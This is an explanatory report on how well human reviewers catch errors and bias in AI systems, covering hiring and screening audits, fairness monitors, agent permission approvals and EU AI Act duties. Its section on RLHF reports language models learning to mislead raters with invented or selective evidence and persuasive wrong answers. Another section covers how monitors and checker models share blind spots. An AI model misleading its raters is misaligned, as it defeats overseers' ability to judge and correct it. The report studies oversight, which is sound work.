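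In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants in criminal cases and received support from a supposed AI system either before or after giving their own judgement. Incorrect support affected their judgements, particularly when it came first.

People who have already answered are less likely to change their minds, whether the recommendation is right or wrong. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment on urgent medical decisions in which recommendations appeared after a delay. Participants had given 58 answers before wrong recommendations appeared, and they changed only two of these to a wrong answer. When the recommendation was correct, they changed 15 wrong answers to right ones and left 51 wrong. The participants chose when to answer, so those who answered early may simply have been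 more confident.

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer matters less if the system is usually right. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. Doctors and AI together did not clearly outperform AI alone.

Recording a reviewer's judgement first does not guarantee independence either. The physicians in the citation experiment all answered first, but they gave up most of their right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Glickman and Sharot's participants also answered first and still drifted towards a biased system. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, show that the reviewer can also influence the system, which may no longer offer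 an independent opinion if she tells it hers first.

The method is slow because the reviewer has to do the whole job. If assessing an applicant takes three minutes, judging all 1,000 takes 50 hours, while reading the 50 shortlisted files takes two and a half hours. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many still checked every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

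Users also dislike being slowed down. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) notes that users gave the lowest ratings to the forcing measures that reduced over-reliance most. An employer that chooses its software by user satisfaction will therefore tend to reject the most effective designs. In *To Trust or to Think*, the benefits of forcing measures went disproportionately to people who enjoy demanding thought, who may not be the ones who most need help.

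### Independent roles

A reviewer who judges first still has to correct the system's work. Buijsman and colleagues would rather give people their own task, because doing it keeps them in practice and does not require them to watch for rare errors. They cite a study in which the quality of consultants' problem-solving dropped by 23 percent when a language model wrote the first draft of their reports. By contrast, drivers reacted as quickly as usual when a car only nudged the wheel and pedal and left the driving to them.

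Their main example is a Swedish breast-screening trial by Dembrower and colleagues (2023). Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial, an AI system also read the mammograms of 55,581 women, and the radiologists did not see its result at this stage. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to call the woman back for tests. The researchers could compare different combinations of readers on the same women. One radiologist and the AI system found 261 cancers, and two radiologists found 250.

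The discussion is important in this design because it settles disagreements. A later analysis of the trial found that radiologists recalled about 5 percent of the women whom only the AI had flagged and 14 percent of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. Yet 22 percent of the recalled women in the first group had cancer, compared with 3 percent in the second. The radiologists seem to have given the AI's flags too little weight.

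MASAI, a larger Swedish trial, divided the work differently. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the system first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with the highest. The radiologists could see the score, and the system marked suspicious areas. This arrangement reduced readings by 44 percent and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. The final results, which *The Lancet* published in 2026, covered cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

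MASAI is strong evidence that AI can improve screening, but it did not test independent judgement, because the radiologists could see the AI's score and marks. The score also determined how many people read each mammogram. If the system underestimated the risk for some group of women, those women would also lose their second reader. Neither trial tested what happens when a system is biased against a group.

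An employer could copy the first design by having the recruiter and the system pick candidates separately, then reviewing anyone either picked. Suppose the system misses 40 of 100 qualified non-native speakers and the recruiter misses 20. Both will miss only about 8 of the same people if their mistakes are unrelated, but may miss as many as 20 if the recruiter has learned to make the same mistakes as the system.

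This would protect applicants from a biased rejection better than a review of the shortlist, since the recruiter could put forward people the system had ranked low. But she would have to assess all 1,000 applicants, and hiring has no test that can settle the disagreements as a biopsy can. The further review would therefore need new information, such as an interview.

### Friction and the reviewer's motivation

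Friction is a design feature that deliberately slows the user down, such as a waiting period or a request for reasons. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces forcing functions, a type of friction, to medicine and aviation. Doctors, for example, may have to name an alternative before they accept a diagnosis. The paper warns that too much friction increases mental effort and can make people perform worse.

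Buijsman and colleagues propose friction for a different purpose, to help people notice when their values are changing. A recruiter might have to write down why a career break matters for a particular job before she rejects someone for it. If she has no good answer, she may realise she picked up the idea from the system's comments. But she may get used to the question and paste in the same sentence every time. Buijsman and colleagues call for more research on whether friction makes people reflect.

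Removing choices reduces the user's effort, and Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) measured its effect on motivation in *Give Me a Choice*. In their experiment, 274 people watched a simulated delivery drone and chose what to do in ten emergencies. The AI left one, two, four or all six actions available, always including the right one. People with only one option made the best decisions because they could not choose wrongly, but they felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful, and both effects grew as the experiment went on. Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous made better decisions, though doing well may have made them feel that way.

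People may find ways around a system that leaves them nothing to decide. Faas and colleagues describe Strich and colleagues' case study of loan officers whose main job was to enter information into an AI system and pass on its decisions. Some began manipulating the information to get the result they wanted. This gave them back some influence, but it hid their overrides from anyone checking the records.

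### Practice without AI

Pilots, doctors and financial controllers already have to refresh their skills regularly. Buijsman and colleagues recommend that people who work with AI on high-risk tasks do the same by solving cases without it. They think this matters most for people still learning the job. They know of no evidence on whether such training also helps people tell when a system is wrong.

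Two earlier findings suggest that time without AI is not enough. Vicente and Matute's participants did not significantly improve while working alone. The Polish endoscopists' unaided results fell even though they still did some colonoscopies without AI. AI may not have caused that decline. Reviewers probably also need to learn which of their unaided answers were wrong. For fairness, that requires an agreed standard, and a trainer who has used the same biased system for years may teach its mistakes as correct answers.

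The table lists the measures and whether researchers have tested them on bias or only on accuracy.

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Evidence | Main limit | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Reviewers cannot see what an output is based on | Heatmaps barely reduced the harm from biased models | Reviewers have to interpret them, and they can make wrong answers persuasive | Bias and accuracy |
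| Uncertainty scores | Reviewers do not know which outputs to question | Hiding wrong predictions partly restored accuracy | A biased system can be confident | Accuracy only |
| Outlier warnings | Systems are less reliable on unfamiliar inputs | Warnings improved decisions in one experiment | Bias can affect ordinary cases | Accuracy only |
| Defeaters | Reviewers lack outside reasons for doubt | Comparisons that changed a personal characteristic helped people notice bias; little evidence on other kinds | Designers have to anticipate the failure | Bias, for those comparisons only |
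| Judging first | Recommendations anchor judgement | Less over-reliance, but judgement can still drift towards a biased system | Slow and unpopular | Mainly accuracy; drift tested with a biased system |
| Independent roles | Correcting a machine dulls attention and skill | One radiologist with AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists | Someone has to settle disagreements | Accuracy only |
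| Friction | People accept outputs or absorb values without thinking | Forcing measures reduced over-reliance; no good evidence on values | Effort, frustration and habit | Accuracy only |
| Practice without AI | Skills fade or never develop | No direct trial with reviewers | Needs reliable feedback | Neither |

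## Checking outcomes over many cases

Practice, friction and better explanations help a reviewer judge a single case, but a skew may be visible only across hundreds of cases. Finding it takes aggregate review, which means checking the pattern of outcomes over many cases.

### Comparing groups

The simplest method is to compare selection rates. An auditor works out what share of each group the system selected, then divides each group's rate by the highest one:

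impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

Under the 80 percent rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The auditor also tests whether chance could explain the gap:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. If the system treated the groups alike, z would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5 percent of the time.

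*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used software from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model decided whether to recommend them by comparing their play with that of people already doing the job.

Overall, the software recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.6 percent of the positions with enough data failed the test for Black applicants, even after correcting for hundreds of tests. These positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

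Totals can hide such gaps because the system may favour different groups for different jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. The system picks 30 Black and 50 white applicants for the first job, and 50 Black and 30 white applicants for the second. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.6, but the system has picked 80 people from each group in total.

To find out whether the system made more mistakes about one group, the employer needs to know the right answer in a sample of cases, because a gap in selection rates does not show this. It could draw 200 rejected native speakers and 200 rejected non-native speakers at random and have a panel assess them without seeing their scores. The panelists should be people who have not worked with the system's scores. If they would have invited 20 of the native speakers and 36 of the non-native speakers, then 10 percent of the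 rejections in the first group were wrong and 18 percent in the second. Chance would seldom produce a gap that large.

### An audit of a whole hiring process

A skew can also enter before or after the software runs. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of the whole selection process at Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment agency. An analyst turns an employer's vacancy into search terms, a platform called TalentClue returns matching profiles, and the analyst picks a shortlist to send to the employer. The audit covered about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

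Overall, the outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women's shortlisting rate was 0.786 times men's. The ratio for women aged 46 to 55 was 0.77. Non-binary candidates had a ratio of 0.295, though there were only 285 of them.

The figure for mid-salary jobs only just fails the 80 percent rule. The data also did not include candidates' skills or experience, so Galdón-Clavell could not check whether the men and women were equally qualified. The gap justifies a closer look at those jobs but does not prove that anyone treated equally qualified candidates differently.

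Another finding was that the records contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although this age group makes up 15.6 percent of Barcelona's labour force. Galdón-Clavell discovered this by comparing the candidates with official labour statistics. Comparing selection rates would not have revealed it, because an employer that looks only at how it treats its applicants will not notice which groups are missing from them.

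The audit could not establish where the disparities came from. The agency kept no record of the profiles that the search left out or of analysts' reasons for choosing candidates, and the vendor did not disclose how its matching worked.

### Paired cases

Paired testing avoids the problem of unequal qualifications. The auditor submits two applications that are identical except for a name or another group marker. If the results differ consistently, the marker must be the reason. Researchers have long sent such pairs to human employers. An employer can test an AI system with thousands of pairs before any real applicant is at risk.

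*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models on 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job, changing the names to suggest different races, ethnicities and Indian castes. It found little or no bias. Several earlier studies it reviews did find racial or gender disparities in how language models rated résumés. The studies used different models, names and questions, so an employer cannot assume either result applies to its own system.

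The way an auditor presents cases to a model can also affect the results. When Roy and colleagues had a model choose between two résumés, the order of the résumés significantly changed its choice. An auditor who always put the white-sounding name first could mistake this effect for racial bias, so auditors need to test each pair in both orders.

A paired test also detects bias only on the marker the auditor varies. A system that ignores names could still score applicants lower for career breaks. To find the transcription fault in the recruiter's system, the auditor would need recordings of native and non-native speakers giving the same answers.

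### Monitors that run with the system

Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) propose a fairness monitor that makes a similar comparison for every real applicant. After the system scores someone, the monitor generates fictional applicants with slightly different data and has the system score them too. It searches for the fictional applicant whose score differs most from the real applicant's, given how alike the two are. If the difference exceeds a set limit, the monitor alerts the reviewer and shows her both cases.

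The limit depends on how much the two applicants' data differ:

fairness score = (allowed difference − actual difference) / allowed difference

Suppose an applicant's score and a near-twin's may differ by at most 5 points. If the applicant scored 40 and the twin 80, the difference is 40 points, so the fairness score is (5 − 40) / 5 = −7. Any negative fairness score triggers an alert.

In an invented example, a university employee called Unica oversees a system that scores 4,096 applicants for a doctoral programme, and a monitor flags three of them. One of the three, Alexa, scores low enough to be rejected. A made-up applicant who is identical to her, except for attending a university ranked one place lower, scores much higher. Unica has to look into the case herself to find that Alexa's university has mostly students of colour and the other does not.

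Biewer and colleagues call their example a toy and do not claim that the monitor is ready for real use. Someone has to decide which applicants count as similar and how far their scores may differ. The search also stops after a set time, so a missing alert does not prove the system was fair. Because the method compares individuals, it can miss unfairness between groups. For example, if a system took a few points off everyone with a strong accent, each difference in scores might stay within the limit. The monitor's records might still help, since an auditor could check whether its alerts concern some groups more often than others.

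Alerts are useful only if they lead reviewers to the right cases. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) measures this by the share of harmed decisions that reviewers would reach after checking a given fraction of all decisions. It compares targeted review with selecting cases at random and with selecting them because the person belongs to a disadvantaged group.

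### Auditing the overrides

A fair system can still lead to unfair decisions if reviewers override it more readily for some people than for others. An override audit therefore compares the system's outputs with the final decisions. In this invented example, the recruiters' overrides turn an acceptable result into a poor one.

| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
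| System's invitations | 100 | 90 |
| Recruiters' removals | 10 | 18 |
| Recruiters' additions | 45 | 18 |
| Final invitations | 135 | 90 |

The system's impact ratio is 0.90, but it falls to 0.67 after human review. The system would have passed an audit of the software alone, and the overall override rate of 4.6 percent would not have revealed the problem either.

The auditor should examine each reviewer's overrides and also pool them across all reviewers, since a gap can come from differences between reviewers, as it did among Kentucky's judges. The auditor also needs a sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted, because those include the errors they missed.

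Later results can show whether the overrides were good decisions. Roy and colleagues cite research by Hoffman and others (2018) that linked managers' exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations with shorter stays in the job. But staying in a job is only a rough measure of doing it well, and a firm never learns how the people it rejected would have done.

### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a case with a known right answer, placed among real ones to measure how well reviewers detect errors. The employer prepares files on which experts have agreed, then attaches a wrong AI output to some and a correct one to others. The reviewer should not be able to tell seeded cases from real ones, and nobody should act on her decisions about the seeded ones.

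If a recruiter catches 30 of 50 seeded errors, her hit rate is 60 percent. The usual approximation for a 95 percent interval is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50) = 0.60 ± 0.136

so her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 74 percent. With 200 seeded errors and the same hit rate, the range would narrow to between 53 and 67 percent. The correct outputs among the seeded cases give her false-alarm rate, which the employer also needs.

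A reviewer's overall hit rate can hide a skew between groups, just as a system's average can. Suppose 25 of the seeded errors disadvantage native speakers and 25 disadvantage non-native speakers. If the recruiter catches 20 of the first kind and 10 of the second, her overall hit rate is 60 percent, but she catches errors against native speakers twice as often as errors against non-native speakers.

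Repeating the test every year would show whether she is getting worse. But seeded cases only test for errors somebody has thought of. Adding many of them also makes errors more common than usual, and a reviewer who notices may become more suspicious. Any bias the experts share will also affect their answers.

### Who checks the reviewers

One person could not do all of this. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. In their hiring case, the hiring manager in the real-time layer can set aside an applicant's score. The technician in the systemic layer monitors fairness measures and can stop the system. Compliance officers decide whether a reported problem is a fairness issue, and they can also stop the system and suggest fixes.

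Each layer of oversight depends on reports from the others. Several garbled transcripts may mean little to the hiring manager, but if she reports them, the technician can check whether they come mostly from non-native speakers. The technician can then warn her to take more care with those applicants. Gaube and colleagues noticed, when writing out the roles for this case, that two people with formal responsibility for oversight might each leave a problem to the other.

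Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, argues that an organisation should plan for failures by its reviewers. He borrows the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who holds that democracies earn trust partly by building in distrust of people in power, through elections, courts and term limits. Reviewers may lack competence or have bad incentives, so somebody should check them too.

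Laux derives six principles from this:

- **Justification.** An organisation should have evidence that its reviewers can do the job, which may require testing them.
- **Periodical mandates.** Auditors should rotate, so that they do not depend on pleasing one client.
- **Collective decisions.** Several people deciding together can limit the damage that one careless or prejudiced person does.
- **Limited competence.** No single oversight body should have all the power, and equally skilled bodies should be able to check one another.
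- **Justiciability and accountability.** People should be able to appeal against decisions and hold reviewers responsible for failures.
- **Transparency.** The public should know how oversight works and how well reviewers did when tested.

He writes mainly about public institutions and accepts that the principles can conflict. For instance, an auditor who moves on every two years may never learn a complicated system well. Groups can also amplify their members' errors. The case for the six principles rests on democratic theory, and nobody has yet shown that organisations that adopt them catch more biased outputs. Testing reviewers is the easiest principle to defend, because without a test an employer has only the reviewers' own accounts of how well they do.

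### The limits of counting

Auditors often lack the data they need. Race was missing for about 60 percent of the pymetrics applicants, and gender for 24 percent of the Barcelona records. If people who expect discrimination are less likely to state their race, the remaining data may understate discrimination. Small groups are also difficult to test. Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, and could test only 772 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants.

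Even with complete data, measures of fairness can conflict. An auditor who calculates ten measures and reports only the most favorable one can make almost any system look fair, so the employer should choose its measures before it sees the results.

Counting outcomes also takes time, and people suffer harm in the meantime. The recruiter in the earlier calculation needed 39 weeks of decisions to detect a 10-point gap. Asharq Al-Awsat's *تحيّزات خفية في أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي لفرز طلبات التوظيف*, a newspaper report on the pymetrics study, reports the researchers' estimate that equal recommendation rates would have advanced about 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian people. The study appeared in 2026, more than three years after the last of those decisions.

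Some auditors also depend on the firm they audit. Laux warns that they may be lenient with a client in the hope of more work. Even without dishonesty, the firm can influence the result by choosing what to measure. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny. Their overall figures agree with those of Bommasani and colleagues, but they had not broken the results down by position. New York City requires audits of hiring tools, and 96 percent of the published audits report passing ratios, according to research that Galdón-Clavell cites.

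*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk in which the computer scientist Motahhare Eslami described how users of online platforms investigate harmful algorithms themselves and uncover problems that formal audits miss. Rejected applicants are less able to do this because they rarely see how the system treated anyone else.

Aggregate review cannot replace examining individual cases. An applicant whose poor microphone garbled her answers may belong to no group that an auditor counts, and only someone who listens to the recording will discover the mistake. Correcting a skew may not help the people it harmed, either. If an employer learns that its shortlist has six too few non-native speakers, it can add the six with the next-highest scores. But bad transcripts distorted those scores, so the six who deserved the places may be much further down the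 list.

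## Reviewing language models and agents whose work is hard to judge

Suppose the recruiter's employer replaces the scoring system with an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps. The agent decides what to search for, reads the applications, summarises the interviews, draws up the shortlist and sends the invitations. The recruiter is still supposed to catch its mistakes.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes why the work of language models and agents is harder to check than a score. A score is a single output that is either about right or not, but a summary can omit or invent details, and the recruiter has no correct version to compare it with because two good summaries of the same interview may differ. An agent also produces plans, searches and messages faster than she can read them, and some of its actions take effect before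 she sees any result.

Bias can enter at any of these steps. If the agent searches only for people with five years of unbroken experience, every summary and every place on the shortlist may look reasonable, but the recruiter will not see the parents and carers whom the search left out.

### Approving one action after another

Many agents ask a human for permission before each action. Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs computer programs, used to do this by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of its permission requests. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93 percent.

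Most of these requests were probably for harmless commands, so the approval rate does not show how many dangerous ones people would have caught. To find out, Anthropic had a research firm run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. An automated check assessed the same commands.

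| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89 percent. Adding the testers to the check would have barely helped, because they caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's.

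Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, though the testers who click fastest may also get through the most requests.

The company that makes the product ran this study and published it to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most programmers. The comparison also leaves out false alarms.

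Users were much more critical when Claude Code proposed a plan for a whole task, rejecting it 39 percent of the time. Some may have wanted something different, but the gap suggests that people will examine an agent's work if they get one substantial thing to judge instead of many small ones.

Many users also stop approving individual steps. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work alone for longer but interrupt it more often during complex tasks. In Baum and Laux's terms, they change from a gate to a switch. This may be a sensible use of their attention, but it works only if they notice when to step in.

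The automated check would not have helped with the recruiter's problem. It looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems, and a search that leaves out people with career breaks is none of these. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even for the dangers the check was built to catch.

Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies for approval fatigue, including batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all of it together. The recruiter's agent could show her its search terms and how many people each one excluded before it wrote any summaries. Employers could also deliberately insert errors and give reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. Another warning sign would be spending no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones.

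The paper does not test these proposals. It acknowledges that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge the reviewers' overall performance. It also considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and responds that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The evidence from Claude Code on whether people adapt is mixed. Experienced users seem to have adapted by interrupting more, but the testers got worse within a single session.

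### When raters reward what looks right

People's judgements also shape language models before anyone uses them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters score or compare a model's answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters cannot tell a correct answer from one that merely looks correct, the training rewards both. Mitchell and colleagues warn that careless approvals of agents' actions could have the same effect if developers treat each approval as a sign of success.

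The best-known experiment on this problem is reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024). It compared the output of two small language models before and after RLHF, one trained to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

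The researchers tried two reward models for the questions. One imitated people's judgements of similar answers, and the other imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests each.

| Task | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | All judgements that were wrong, before → after |
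|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The raters' hit rate on programs, meaning the share of incorrect programs they caught, fell from about 70 to 52 percent. The trained models were barely more accurate than before, but people approved their work more often. Raters still used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs, so they had not become lazier. Wrong answers now came with consistent arguments and invented or selective evidence, and the programs were harder to read.

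A later re-examination undermined the claim that ordinary training had caused this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a paper on the ICLR Blogposts site, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models had judged answers without seeing the passage. The language model had seen only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86 to 88 percent of cases was too little to determine the answer. It could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and could earn more reward only by making its answers sound correct.

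Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward, using full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original experiment the reward had risen but accuracy had not. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the part with human raters.

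Wen and colleagues' experiment therefore still shows that people often approve a persuasive wrong answer, even with the source in front of them. It is no longer good evidence that normal RLHF produces such answers, or how often. The flaw is also informative, because a reward model without the passage is much like a recruiter who can see a summary but not the recording.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and other work supports this. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of a model's responses that received a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80 percent. RLHF also made empty rhetoric, misleading half-truths, vague wording and unverified claims more common in one of the paper's tests.

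Raters may also hold weaker views than the method assumes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that people's ratings of identical content had spanned the entire scale. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain why. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants did not object in 91 percent of these cases. One praised the rejected response for being "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

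This does not prove that the original choices were bad, and a rater who notices the switch may not bother to report it. But Wu also showed that bad ratings are hard to detect afterwards. Swapping 10 percent of the preferences in a training set lowered the reward model's accuracy on the usual test by only 0.9 percentage points.

Wu's swaps were mostly random, and random mistakes tend to cancel out with enough raters, but a bias that raters share does not. If most raters take an unbroken career as a sign of commitment, hiring more of them will make the reward model reproduce that preference more reliably.

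### Assistants that look for flaws

The main proposal for helping reviewers with work they cannot easily judge is to give them an AI assistant that looks for flaws. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind, where researchers call it amplified oversight. People recruited online and an AI fact-checker that could search the web both judged whether 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini models were factually accurate.

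The AI was right 87.7 percent of the time and individual people 75.1 percent. Taking the majority verdict of several people raised their accuracy to 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority was right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Jain and colleagues therefore used people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

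The researchers then tried ten kinds of assistance. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation or confidence. When they saw only search results and selected quotations, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. With this help, overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent, the best result in the study.

As people became better at the task, the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of help that pushed them towards an answer made them perform worse. An employer that tested an assistant only on new reviewers would miss these effects.

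Dividing the work this way also meant that people never saw many of the errors. By calculation, the best arrangement got about 167 sentences wrong, and about 125 of those were among the 1,638 that the AI decided without human review. Biased decisions would also go unreviewed if the system was confident in them.

Other forms of assistance have had mixed results. Jain and colleagues cite a study of CriticGPT, a model that criticises other models' work. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. They also cite research on debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. Debate helped only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

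### Checkers with the same blind spots

An assistant is most useful when it catches errors that the first system makes, so the two should not make the same mistakes. This is the independence premise applied to a machine. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how far two models' mistakes overlap. For yes/no answers, their measure comes down to

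similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose a system and its checker are each right 90 percent of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 82 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91 percent, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. In 1,000 cases, the system makes 100 mistakes. An unrelated checker would miss 10 of them, but this checker misses 55. It also raises half as many false alarms, 45 instead of 90, so users may well think it is the better checker.

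Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge the answers of 39 others. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. One judge rated a small model from its own family 71 percent correct and a larger model from another company 67 percent. The small model had scored lower than the larger one on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 41 percent to 51 percent.

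They also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. The evidence is correlational, and they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. They have no established explanation for the trend.

The problem extends to hiring. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this may come from quirks in the human ratings, which would make every model appear wrong in the same way. But on one set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by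 chance.

Newer and different AI judges do not seem to have solved this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that they tended to make the same errors, even when the language models were the companies' more advanced ones. The results do not show whether these errors came from shared training, unclear marking conventions or disagreement among the human raters.

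Buying the checker from a second company is therefore a weak safeguard. Giving the checker different information, such as the original recordings instead of the transcripts, may help more.

### Restored judgement or a second system to trust

An assistant could tell the recruiter that the summary is fair, or it could show her three passages the summary left out so that she can judge for herself. The first design gives her another verdict to accept. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater who gets the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which could cancel the benefit of having a person there. The results of Jain and colleagues favour showing her the passages.

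Even then, the recruiter depends on the assistant to choose the passages. If both models count a career break against an applicant, the summary and the selected passages may both omit the applicant's explanation. The recruiter would find it only by listening to recordings that the assistant had not pointed her to.

Jain and colleagues also tested only factual accuracy. No search result can settle how much a career break should count, so the recruiter would still need her own standard of fairness.

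An employer can measure which effect an assistant has by planting test cases that the assistant gets wrong. If a recruiter catches 40 percent of the errors in those cases when working alone and 15 percent with the assistant, she has shifted her reliance to a second system, the assistant, even if she now catches more errors overall.

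## What the law requires of a human reviewer

The main European laws on human review specify who the reviewer should be, what she should know and what she must be free to do. They do not explicitly require an employer to measure how many biased outputs its recruiter catches, which it could do by planting test cases.

Suppose the recruiter is experienced, has taken the vendor's training course, reads every shortlisted file and is allowed to change any result. She still doesn't notice that the system scores non-native speakers too low. Whether she satisfies the law depends on which law applies and how strictly a court reads it.

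### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed duties for high-risk systems. These include systems for recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The Act divides responsibility for oversight between providers, which develop the systems, and deployers, which use them.

*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, providers must enable reviewers to do what is listed in the first column below. These duties do not apply yet, so the second column is based only on the article's wording.

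| What the reviewer must be able to do | Could she do it and still miss bias? |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance | Probably not, if the bias comes from a fault such as bad transcription. If the system learned it from past decisions, it may be how the system normally performs |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Yes |
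| Interpret the output correctly | Perhaps. She may know what a score of 40 means but not that the score is too low |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system | Yes |
| Stop the system safely | Yes |

On a narrow reading of the law, a provider could comply by supplying clear instructions, a warning and an override button. A stricter court could focus on the word "effectively" and the aim of protecting fundamental rights. If nobody using the system can detect discrimination, it's hard to see how their oversight minimises the risk of it.

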